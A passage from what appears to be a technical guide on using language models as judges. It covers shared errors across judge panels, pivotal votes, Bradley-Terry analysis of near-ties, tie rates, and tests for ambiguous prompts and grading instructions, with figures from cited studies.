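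Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Ambiguity could therefore explain most of these shared errors, but not the ten on which the raters were unanimous. In one case, the criterion was whether a chatbot's reply used a given fact, but the record contained a placeholder instead of a fact. All three raters marked the criterion as met, and all the judges marked it as not met. In another, two trained raters put a language learner's essay at level 2 out of 5 for grammar, while all the judges put it at level 1.

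These examples count against the view that models err together only where people disagree, but they don't prove that the models share a defect. In the first case, the judges followed the text of the criterion more closely than the raters did. In the second, the raters' training may have taught them expectations of learners that the written levels left out. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot separate missing conventions like these from other causes, such as similar training data. Whatever the cause, another model given the same instruction will probably repeat the error. If the cause is a missing convention, adding it to the instruction should help more than adding a judge.

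In the same study, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets, so agreement between models can't replace agreement with people. On one dataset of whole dialogues, their average agreement was 0.61 with each other and 0.35 with the labels, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

### Judges that disagree but share a bias

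Judges on a panel can disagree often without being independent. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The average kappa between two judges was only about 0.40 when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 0.38 without one.

Much of this disagreement may be noise. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, the judges' verdicts were inconsistent in 31.4% of comparisons on average. Even so, seven of the eight judges favoured advertisements at the end of the answer, with or without the label. Human readers also preferred labelled advertisements at the end, but they preferred unlabelled ones late in the answer itself.

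A majority vote can reduce noise, but it doesn't remove a preference that the judges share. The eight judges' majority predicted human choices less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human preferences from the benchmark. Choosing between A, B and a tie, the small model was right 50.5% of the time with the label and 55.8% without it.

### When one more vote can change the result

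A different kind of evidence, such as running a program's tests, might catch errors that several language models share. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, examined what happens when such a check replaces one judge's vote. In a panel of seven, it can turn a 4 to 3 vote into 3 to 4, but a 5 to 2 vote can only become 4 to 3. In general, if s of k judges vote for one answer and k is odd, replacing a single vote can change the winner only when

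|2s − k| = 1.

Shu calls these votes pivotal. The rule follows from arithmetic, so it holds however accurate the check is. Adding judges has a similar limit, since two new judges can overturn a 4 to 3 vote but not a 5 to 2 vote.

The experiment measured how much the check helps on pivotal votes. Seven judges decided whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, and the check ran about 20% of each program's tests. The reference label recorded whether the program passed the full set of tests. Shu replaced one judge with the check and averaged the results over every possible choice of judge.

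| Panel's vote | Programs | Panel's errors | Change in accuracy from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 525 | 199 | +11.2 points |
| 5 to 2 or wider | 2,716 | 370 | 0 |

A developer could therefore have skipped the check on 84% of the programs without changing any result. The panel was wrong more often on narrow votes, but 370 of its 569 errors (65%) were shared by too many judges for the check's one vote to correct.

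Overall accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. It reached 85.6% when the check always replaced a judge on the majority side, so that the check decided every 4 to 3 vote. The best single judge was right 87.2% of the time and the check alone 87.6%, so both were more accurate than any version of the panel. A developer with a check this good should use its verdict alone instead of counting it as one vote among seven.

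The check used some of the same tests as the reference label, so it could never reject a program labeled correct. Checks on ordinary chatbot responses are rarely this reliable, and Shu tested only code. The arithmetic applies to any majority vote, but the size of the gain may differ on other tasks.

### What panels do well

The evidence so far mostly compares panels with their best member. A developer without labels doesn't know which member that is, so comparing the panel with a typical member may be fairer. When only one judge makes a mistake, the others will usually outvote that judge, so a panel can do much better than its average member even when the judges share many other errors.

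In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight small open-weight models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, two at a time and in both orders. The researchers ranked the summaries from these comparisons and measured how closely the rankings matched human scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The judges averaged 0.386 individually, while a jury that gave them equal weight reached 0.494.

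The researchers then weighted the judges by reliability, without using any human labels. Let s_i and s_j be the quality of two summaries, and let σ_k be a number that describes how noisy judge k is. Their model, BT-σ, assumes that

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = (s_i − s_j) / σ_k.

A judge with a large σ_k gives probabilities close to 50% even when the summaries differ a lot in quality, so its comparisons have less influence on the ranking. The method fits the quality of every summary and the noise of every judge to all the comparisons at once. A judge gets a low σ_k if its preferences are strong and fit a single ranking, and a high one if it often contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

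Weighting raised the match with human scores slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 with the same ranking method, but identifying it as the best required human scores. The weighted jury did just as well without them, which is probably the strongest practical case for a panel.

However, the method rewards consistency, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the weights will not remove a stable bias shared by most of the judges, such as a preference for long responses. The method also needs the probabilities that each judge assigns to its possible answers, which many commercial models do not provide.

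A developer who has labels can estimate the weights directly, but this helped little in Kohli's experiment. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had with independent votes.

Weak judges may be more useful for estimating confidence than for picking winners. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with their few most accurate members on four sets of labelled pairs. Dropping the weak judges sometimes improved raw accuracy. But after Li used half of the labels to correct the panel's probabilities, they were better than those from the top five judges on all four sets. A weak judge can help because its dissent may mark a difficult pair. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful if the developer knows this, because its verdicts can be reversed.

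Li's theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which Kohli's measurements contradict. Li's reported results are also surprisingly good. On RewardBench, the full panel's average log loss was 0.006, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.4% every time. Kohli's nine judges had a majority accuracy of 92.7% on a sample from the same benchmark. Li's panel was much larger and consisted mostly of reward models, but that may not explain so large a difference. The size of Li's result needs confirmation, though its direction is plausible.

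### Another judge or another run

The formula for effective votes allows a rough comparison between running the same judge again and calling a different one. When Yang and colleagues reran single judges on LLMBar, errors correlated across a judge's runs at about 0.7 for the MiniMax models and about 0.95 for the Qwen3 models. The table compares the 0.7 with the 0.391 that Kohli found between different models.

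| Votes | Runs of one judge (r = 0.7) | Different models (r = 0.391) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | 2.56 |

At these rates, one vote from each of two models gives slightly more effective votes than any number of runs of the first model. With a correlation of 0.95, even unlimited runs would give only 1.05 effective votes. The two correlations come from different tasks, so the exact values won't carry over. Effective votes also measure only how much the errors overlap, so adding a second judge that is much less accurate than the first can still make the result worse.

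The ten-run design, with the responses shown in both orders, should still come before adding a second judge. More runs of the same judge are useful for measuring its vote share more precisely or finding out which response it usually prefers.

If the first judge is unanimous in both orders, the next calls should go to a different model, because ten more runs of the first would almost certainly produce the same verdict, right or wrong. Switching models matters most where a mistake would have serious consequences. Most of the benefit comes from the second and third judges. In Kohli's data, the last four of nine judges together added only about 0.2 effective votes.

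The second judge should be accurate and make different mistakes from the first, and coming from a different company is weak evidence of that. A developer with a labelled sample can measure the overlap in their mistakes directly. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. If one judge is clearly better than the rest on the sample, its verdict should stand, and the others can flag pairs for human review instead of outvoting it.

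## Splits that come from responses of nearly equal quality

If the two slow-cooker responses are about equally good, a 6 to 4 vote may reflect how close they are rather than a flaw in the judge. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the closer two items are in quality, the closer each one's chance of winning is to 50%. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, uses a version of this model to turn votes into a ranking.

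### The Bradley-Terry model

In this model, each response i has a strength θ_i. The chance that the judge prefers response i to response j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

This is the logistic function of the gap. It equals 0.5 when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The table assumes independent runs, no ties and no position bias.

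| Gap in strength | Expected vote share of the stronger response | Chance that five runs are unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 7% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% |

Even if nothing is wrong with the judge, five runs will split 93% of the time when the gap in quality between the two responses is 0.2, but only 22% of the time when the gap is 3. In the second case, the split will nearly always be 4 to 1.

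Votes on a single pair can't test the Bradley-Terry model, because every vote share short of unanimity fits some quality gap. A 6 to 4 vote, for example, fits a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With three responses, the model makes a testable prediction, because the odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or in about 86% of votes.

The gap also depends on the judge's temperature. A lower temperature makes the votes more lopsided, so the same two responses can be nearly tied at one temperature and further apart at a lower one.

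Splits on a close pair are easier to justify when the responses differ on a matter of preference than when they differ on a matter of fact. If the developer wants to know how people would vote, and 55% of them would prefer A, a judge that picks A in 55% of runs represents them well. But if B contains a small factual error and A does not, a good judge should pick A every time.

### Close and distant pairs in two collections of texts

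Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether judges are inconsistent mainly on pairs close in quality. They used texts whose quality people had already measured, taking 200 from each of two educational collections. CLEAR contains excerpts from school reading. Teachers had compared the excerpts two at a time and picked the one that students would understand more easily. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that human raters had graded from 1 to 6.

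Six judges compared the texts in pairs, once in each order. Brocai and Becker then sorted the pairs by the gap between the two texts' human scores. In the table, "close" and "wide" give the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same text in both orders, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. "Ranking" gives the correlation between the judge's ranking of the texts and the human one.

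| Judge | CLEAR: close | Wide | Ranking | ASAP: close | Wide | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
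| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Every judge was more consistent on pairs with a wide gap in quality. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the pairs closest in quality and 4% of those furthest apart. GPT-5.4-nano was about as consistent overall (0.78, against 0.80 for mini), but its ranking was significantly worse.

Brocai and Becker next asked which measures of consistency predict an accurate ranking. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the widest quarter had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy and was the only one of five measures to reach statistical significance. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter. Leaving out Gemma 3 4B, the obvious outlier, lowers the 0.90 only to about 0.85.

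With only 12 points from six judges, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so the 0.56 may well be real. Finding one significant result and one non-significant result also does not prove that the two differ. Both collections are educational, and neither contains chatbot responses. The finding is good evidence that contradictions on wide pairs are a bad sign, but weaker evidence that a judge's overall consistency is uninformative.

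The experiment reversed the order of the texts instead of repeating identical calls, which affects what it shows about the Bradley-Terry model. A judge that drew at random on close pairs would pick the same text in both orders at least half the time, but Gemma 3 4B did so only 9% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's contradictions favoured the first text on CLEAR and the second text on ASAP. So the judge's preference between the texts was weak enough for position bias to decide most of these verdicts. Position bias is a different mechanism from random noise, though both concentrate splits on close pairs.

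In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the identical comparisons. GPT-4.1 saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a margin from 0 (no preference) to 2 (a strong preference both times). She took the margin from one run and counted changed verdicts between two others, so that chance in a single run could not by itself produce a link between small margins and changed verdicts.

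| Margin in the separate run | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose outcome changed on a rerun | 43.4% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2% of prompts. The margins come from the judge, not from human scores. Yorke's data therefore show that the judge is unstable when its preference is weak, but not that the responses were equally good. She notes that an ambiguous prompt could produce the same pattern.

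### Why a ranking can survive unstable verdicts

Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. At a gap of 0.2, the odds favor the better response by only 1.2 to 1, so a reversal is weak evidence that the judge has gone wrong. At a gap of 3, the odds are 20 to 1, and a reversal is much stronger evidence.

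Brocai and Becker simulated human verdicts and a set of judges that each agreed with those verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more a judge's disagreements fell on wide pairs, the worse its ranking became. The effect was smaller when the judges agreed with the verdicts more often, or when they chose at random on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

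Among their real judges, Gemma 3 4B picked the same text in both orders on only 22% of CLEAR pairs, yet its ranking was not significantly worse than that of GPT-5.4-nano, which did so on 78%. When the verdicts from the two orders conflict, the pair counts as a tie, so the ranking depends on the pairs where the judge's preference was strong enough to overcome position bias. Removing the ASAP pairs with equal human grades slightly improved every judge's ranking, by 0.01 to 0.06.

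Random verdicts affect a ranking of models less than they affect individual comparisons, because they partly cancel across prompts. If a developer compares two models on 500 prompts and 100 of the verdicts are coin flips, the number of those 100 that the first model wins has a standard deviation of 5, or one percentage point of its overall win rate. In Yorke's three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, although an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between runs. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled.

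A stable ranking may still be wrong. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions and had a small judge, gpt-oss-20b, pick the answer it was more confident was correct. They compared the resulting Bradley-Terry ranking of 10 to 27 models per benchmark with the ranking by accuracy.

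On four benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 and ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, they ordered 20% of pairs differently. That is still a respectable result, given that the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself.

About 58% of the comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones, so neither answer was better in accuracy. A ranking built from these pairs alone still disagreed with the accuracy ranking on only 16% of model pairs. One reason is that weaker models often kept repeating themselves after their final answer. When such repetition was added to one answer, the chance that another judge, o3, would pick that answer fell from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no detectable effect when exactly one answer was correct.

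This result is encouraging but partly lucky, since the judge's preference between equally accurate answers helped the ranking because repetition happened to go with low accuracy. In the 500-prompt example, if the judge always broke the 100 near-ties in favour of the longer response, and one model always wrote the longer one, that model's win rate would rise by 10 points. Errors on close pairs can distort win rates substantially when they all favour the same model, but have little effect when they go in both directions.

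### When close pairs matter

When a developer compares leading models, most pairs of responses are close in quality, so even random errors can change the result. Yorke's three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models because several models ranked near it had scores within about two points of one another.

Ayyagari's ten reruns show the same contrast. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings, the top model, top three and top five never changed, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five had different members in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Remeli and Hardt mostly avoided this problem by dropping models within one percentage point of another's accuracy. Restoring such models on one benchmark reduced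 the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, a stricter measure than the one above) only from 0.85 to 0.82.

A more serious worry with a single split is that the responses may differ a lot in a way the judge misses. The ASAP essays give a rough idea of how often this happens. Combining GPT-5.4-mini's consistency at each score gap with the number of pairs at that gap shows which gaps produced its contradictory verdicts.

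| Difference between human grades | Share of all pairs | Share of GPT-5.4-mini's split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 or more | 27% | 16% |

A split raised the chance that the essays had equal grades from 28% to only 40%. In about one split in six, the raters had graded the essays at least two points apart on a six-point scale. The table may understate how informative a ten-run split would be, because human grades are noisy and the model judged each pair only twice. Even so, the table is a poor basis for reading a split as "about equally good".

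People and models may also find different things hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated on four qualities. They used a relative of the Bradley-Terry model to predict each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and which of the four qualities was being rated. They counted an item as hard for people or for models if that group's ratings stayed unusually far from the predictions.

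The largest gap was in factual consistency, which means whether the summary is true to the article. The models found 74.7% of the consistency items hard, compared with 50.8% for people. Coherence items were hard more often for people (57.3%) than for the models (34.8%). Across all items, difficulty for people had almost no correlation (0.09) with difficulty for the models.

The result concerns scattered ratings of single summaries, not split verdicts between two, and the largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters. But it suggests how a judge could mistake two summaries of unequal quality for near equals. If both read equally well but one gives the wrong date, a judge that doesn't check the article has no reason to prefer either.

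The Bradley-Terry model also gives each response a single strength, but responses can be good in different ways. Suppose B beats A on clarity and brevity, A beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats B on accuracy and brevity. A judge that counts the three qualities equally will prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, a cycle that no set of strengths can produce.

Brocai and Becker found practically no such cycles for any judge in either collection. When three verdicts were inconsistent, the judge had usually treated A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, but preferred A to C. This would happen if two gaps too small to notice added up to a noticeable one. However, the judges were comparing texts of the same kind for readability or overall essay quality, where a single strength for each text may be enough to explain the verdicts. The finding may not carry over to chatbot responses, which can differ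 in more ways.

Asking the judge about each quality separately can show whether a split pair is a near-tie, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) does for the logic, rhetoric and dialectic of arguments. If the judge unanimously prefers A on accuracy and B on clarity, a 5 to 5 vote on overall quality should not be treated as a near-tie.

### Whether a recorded tie means equal quality

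Allowing ties lets a judge that finds two responses equal avoid picking one, but the number of ties depends heavily on the judge and the judging method.

In the argument study, human raters called 14% to 18% of comparisons ties, while one model called 63% to 74% of them ties, depending on the prompt. Larger models called ties less often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the opposite winner to the human voter 1,102 times, partly because it called so few ties. A method that scored the facts in each answer did so 817 times.

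A judge's tie rate can change with its prompt. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only a verdict, which also meant dropping several other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% on the same pairs. Her ties include pairs on which the judge's preferences in the two response orders cancelled out, so some may reflect position bias. Recording whether each tie was an actual verdict or the average of two opposite ones would let developers distinguish the two cases.

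A tie in human votes also doesn't necessarily mean that the two models are equally capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were ties. Models with similar ratings tied barely more often than other pairs, although they should tie more often if ties reflect equal capability. Ties were slightly less common than average only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

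Ties depended more on the prompt. In a sample of 3,000 labeled by GPT-4.1, ties were 37% more likely on the prompts rated easiest and 35% more likely on those rated most objective. Ignoring ties also made rating systems slightly better at predicting later votes, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%.

This is evidence against treating a tie as a sign that two models are equally capable, but the tie itself can still be correct. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the two responses are equally good, however much the models differ elsewhere. A tie can also mean that both responses are bad, so a developer who plans to use one of them should provide separate options for "both good" and "both bad".

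### Testing a split for a near-tie

A developer can check whether a split comes from nearly equal quality by scoring the two responses separately, repeating the pairwise comparison with ties allowed, and running the judge on a control pair with a known large difference in quality.

The judge first scores each response on its own about ten times. With the variation that Yagubyan measured, the difference between two averages of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.27 points out of 10, so a gap below half a point is compatible with no difference. Close scores alone don't show that two responses are nearly equal in quality, because Yagubyan's judges sometimes consistently picked the same response despite them. Feng and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the poorly calibrated scale a judge uses when it scores a response alone.

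Scores can also match because the judge uses so few values. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed 480 chatbot responses that had scores from GPT-4.1-nano and reference labels from GPT-5. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of them exactly 0.85 out of 1. The published totals imply that GPT-5's labels differed for more than 90% of the pairs in which both responses scored 0.85. Equal scores therefore did not establish equal quality, although some of the differences may have been tiny and most of the pairs joined answers to different prompts.

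The control pair shows whether the judge can detect a large difference. In a small example from Sood's data, the judge scored one model's responses against those of three alternatives to the same prompts.

| Alternative | Pairs | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of the model | 14 | 12 |
| A version with an altered prompt | 15 | 9 |
| An unhelpful version | 20 | 2 |

The judge rarely gave the model and its clone different scores, but it nearly always scored the unhelpful version differently from the model, and it agreed with GPT-5 on all 18 pairs where the scores differed. This makes the ties with the clone more credible. However, ties may still hide small differences in quality, because the judge gave equal scores in 9 of 15 cases with the altered prompt, even though GPT-5 rated those responses somewhat higher on average.

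The control should differ in a way that matters for the pair. For the slow cooker, the developer could compare response A with a copy that says to put the cooker on a folded towel. An obviously rude or empty response would be a poor control, because a judge could reject it and still miss a safety error.

| Separate scores | Verdicts with ties allowed | Control pair | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
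| Close | Mostly ties | Clear winner | A near-tie, as far as this judge can tell |
| Close | Votes for both A and B, few ties | Clear winner | Possibly a near-tie; compare individual qualities |
| Clearly different | Split | Clear winner | Probably not a near-tie; check each order separately |
| Any | Any | Split or tie | The judge cannot detect this kind of difference reliably |

If the original ten runs allowed ties, the test takes 20 scoring calls and ten calls for the control pair. Many split pairs of the same kind can share one control, so the average falls to nearly 20 calls per split pair. When the last row applies, the developer needs a different judge model or a human judge.

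## Splits that come from an ambiguous prompt or grading instruction

Suppose a user gives two chatbots a long document and the prompt "summarise this report". Response A is three sentences long, while response B fills a page and covers every finding. A judge compares them 20 times, ten times in each order, and votes 11 to 9 for A, with little difference between the orders. The better response depends on whether the user wanted a quick overview or something to read instead of the report, which the prompt doesn't specify. The judge may have assumed the user wanted an overview in some runs and a replacement for the report in others.

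### Ambiguity in the prompt and in the judge's instruction

In the summary example, the user's prompt is ambiguous, but the grading instruction can be ambiguous too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions understand differently. A user might ask a clear question about how a wealth tax works, and the judge could still split its votes because the rubric doesn't specify which objections to the tax deserve coverage.

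An unclear grading instruction is easier to fix than an ambiguous prompt, because the developer wrote the instruction and a single correction applies to every pair. Prompts come from users, and each one may leave out something different.

Such prompts are common in the benchmarks that developers use to test judges. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five datasets, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o classed only 1.9% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several distinct meanings, like "What is a transformer?". It classed 18.3% as lacking essential information, like "What is the best team in the league?", and 76.2% as open-ended enough to allow many different detailed answers. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries (53%) needed more context.

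### Models and people divide over the same texts

The most direct evidence that ambiguity splits votes comes from text classification, in which a model labels one text instead of comparing two responses. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacks the opponent and whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. For each study, the three researchers and 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same 100 texts using the same codebook, a written set of definitions and rules. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases.

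The human coders' agreement varied widely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents and −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. The models agreed more with the humans on tasks where the humans agreed more with one another. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the humans' alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven tasks, the humans averaged 0.28 with one another, and those models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the humans.

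The researchers then checked whether the models disagreed with one another on the same texts as the humans. If p is the share of models that answer yes, their measure of disagreement is

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly.

| Tasks | Model disagreement, humans unanimous | Model disagreement, humans split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 (565 texts) | 0.250 (135 texts) |
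| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 (440 texts) | 0.239 (260 texts) |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the humans. Their disagreement was still fairly modest, since a vote of 11 to 2 among 13 models has an impurity of 0.26.

People can disagree about a text because it is difficult, even if the rules are clear. If difficulty is the cause, people who know the subject should disagree less. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies and gave them the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, when coin flips would give 50%. Their disagreement on the second group makes ambiguity a more likely explanation, but the sample is small and even experts can find a clear question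 hard.

### What a clearer codebook changed

Revising the codebook is a better test because it changes the rules but not the texts. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one task, in which coders classified internal US government advice from Cold War crises as mainly about the adversary's politics or mainly about military matters. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, examples and guidance on mixed texts. For instance, a text that focuses on politics counts as political even if it mentions military causes.

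With the longer instructions, the humans' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, possibly because the instructions were too complex for them. If a weak judge stays divided after a clarification, the original instruction may still have been ambiguous.

One obvious weakness of the human result is that the three coders had already labelled the same texts once, and one of them wrote the new codebook. A separate experiment avoided this problem by using paid online workers, with 10 randomly assigned to the old codebook and 12 to the new one. All of them labelled the same 20 texts. Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with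 the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Coders can also agree more because they have adopted an arbitrary convention. That probably didn't happen here, because under the new codebook the researchers disagreed with the original study's annotators about as often as with one another. The main limitation is that the result comes from only one of 14 tasks, and that task was classification rather than pairwise comparison.

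### Whether repeated runs of one model reveal ambiguity

The figures so far compare different models. Nakamura and colleagues also ran seven open-weight models ten times each on all 1,400 texts, at a temperature of 1, and recorded how often a model changed its label at least once. They separately gave the same models 64 versions of the codebook prompt, made by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as the definition or the classification rules. The table shows both results, with those for the 64 prompts given as Gini impurities for the seven tasks with higher human agreement.

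| Model | Label changed in ten identical runs: humans agree | Humans split | Disagreement across 64 prompts: humans agree | Humans split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.058 | 0.157 |
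| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.053 | 0.161 |

Identical runs gave a statistically significant signal for only the first three models. Even GPT-OSS 20B, which had the strongest signal, gave the same label in all ten runs on 59% of the texts that the humans disagreed on. Gemma 3 27B did so on 98% of them.

Changing the prompt revealed ambiguity in more models than repeating it did. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no sign of ambiguity when the prompt stayed the same, but their labels depended much more on the prompt when the humans were split. The same six models showed this pattern in the tasks with lower human agreement, and Mistral 7B was the exception in both groups. One explanation is that a model tends to interpret the same words the same way each time, so identical runs don't reveal the ambiguity, but a different prompt can change the interpretation.

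### The clarification test

A developer can test directly whether the missing detail decides the verdict:

1. Write down the plausible readings of the prompt, preferably before looking at the two responses.
2. Add one reading to the prompt and leave the responses and the judge's instruction unchanged.
3. Rerun the judge as many times as before, with half the runs in each order.
4. Repeat this for each of the other readings, and compare the votes.

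In the summary example, the results might look like this. (The numbers are invented.)

| Prompt that the judge sees | Votes for A (short) | Votes for B (long) |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this report" | 11 | 9 |
| "Summarise this report in three sentences" | 20 | 0 |
| "Summarise this report, covering every finding" | 0 | 20 |

The judge chooses consistently once the user's intent is clear. A judge with a 55% preference for A would vote 20 to 0 less than once in 100,000 tries, so sampling noise can't explain the change. Noise could explain a smaller change, because the same judge would give A at least 14 of 20 votes about 13% of the time.

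To test the judge's instruction, the developer keeps the user's prompt fixed and clarifies a term in the instruction, for example by stating whether "better" gives more weight to brevity or completeness. Clarifying the prompt and the instruction at once would not show which caused the split.

A rewording test has to keep the task or rubric constant, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires. A clarification deliberately narrows the task, so the developer should record votes on the clarified version separately from those in the rewording test.

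A model can draft the readings, but a person should check them. Malaviya and colleagues gave models underspecified queries and had them write follow-up questions, such as what the budget for a holiday is, along with possible answers. Human raters considered about 76% of the questions important and about 75% of the answer sets complete, so a developer who relies on a model alone will sometimes miss the reading that matters.

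### Variation between readings and within them

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method generates several clarified versions of an input, collects a model's answers to each, and divides the total entropy of the answers into two parts:

total = entropy of the votes pooled across all readings,
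within readings = average entropy of the votes under each reading,
between readings = total − within readings.

The between-readings part is high when the answer depends on the reading, and the within-readings part is high when the model is still undecided after a clarification. The table applies the method to three possible results for the two summaries, giving both readings equal weight.

| "In three sentences" (A to B) | "Covering every finding" (A to B) | Total (bits) | Between readings | Within readings |
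|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 0 to 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 17 to 3 | 5 to 15 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 11 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The total is almost the same in all three rows, so the pooled votes alone can't distinguish them. In the first row, the reading accounts for all the variation. In the last, the clarifications make no difference, so the cause must be something else, such as a near-tie, a weakness in the judge or a reading the developer didn't think of. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and sampling randomness as sources of uncertainty in language models generally.

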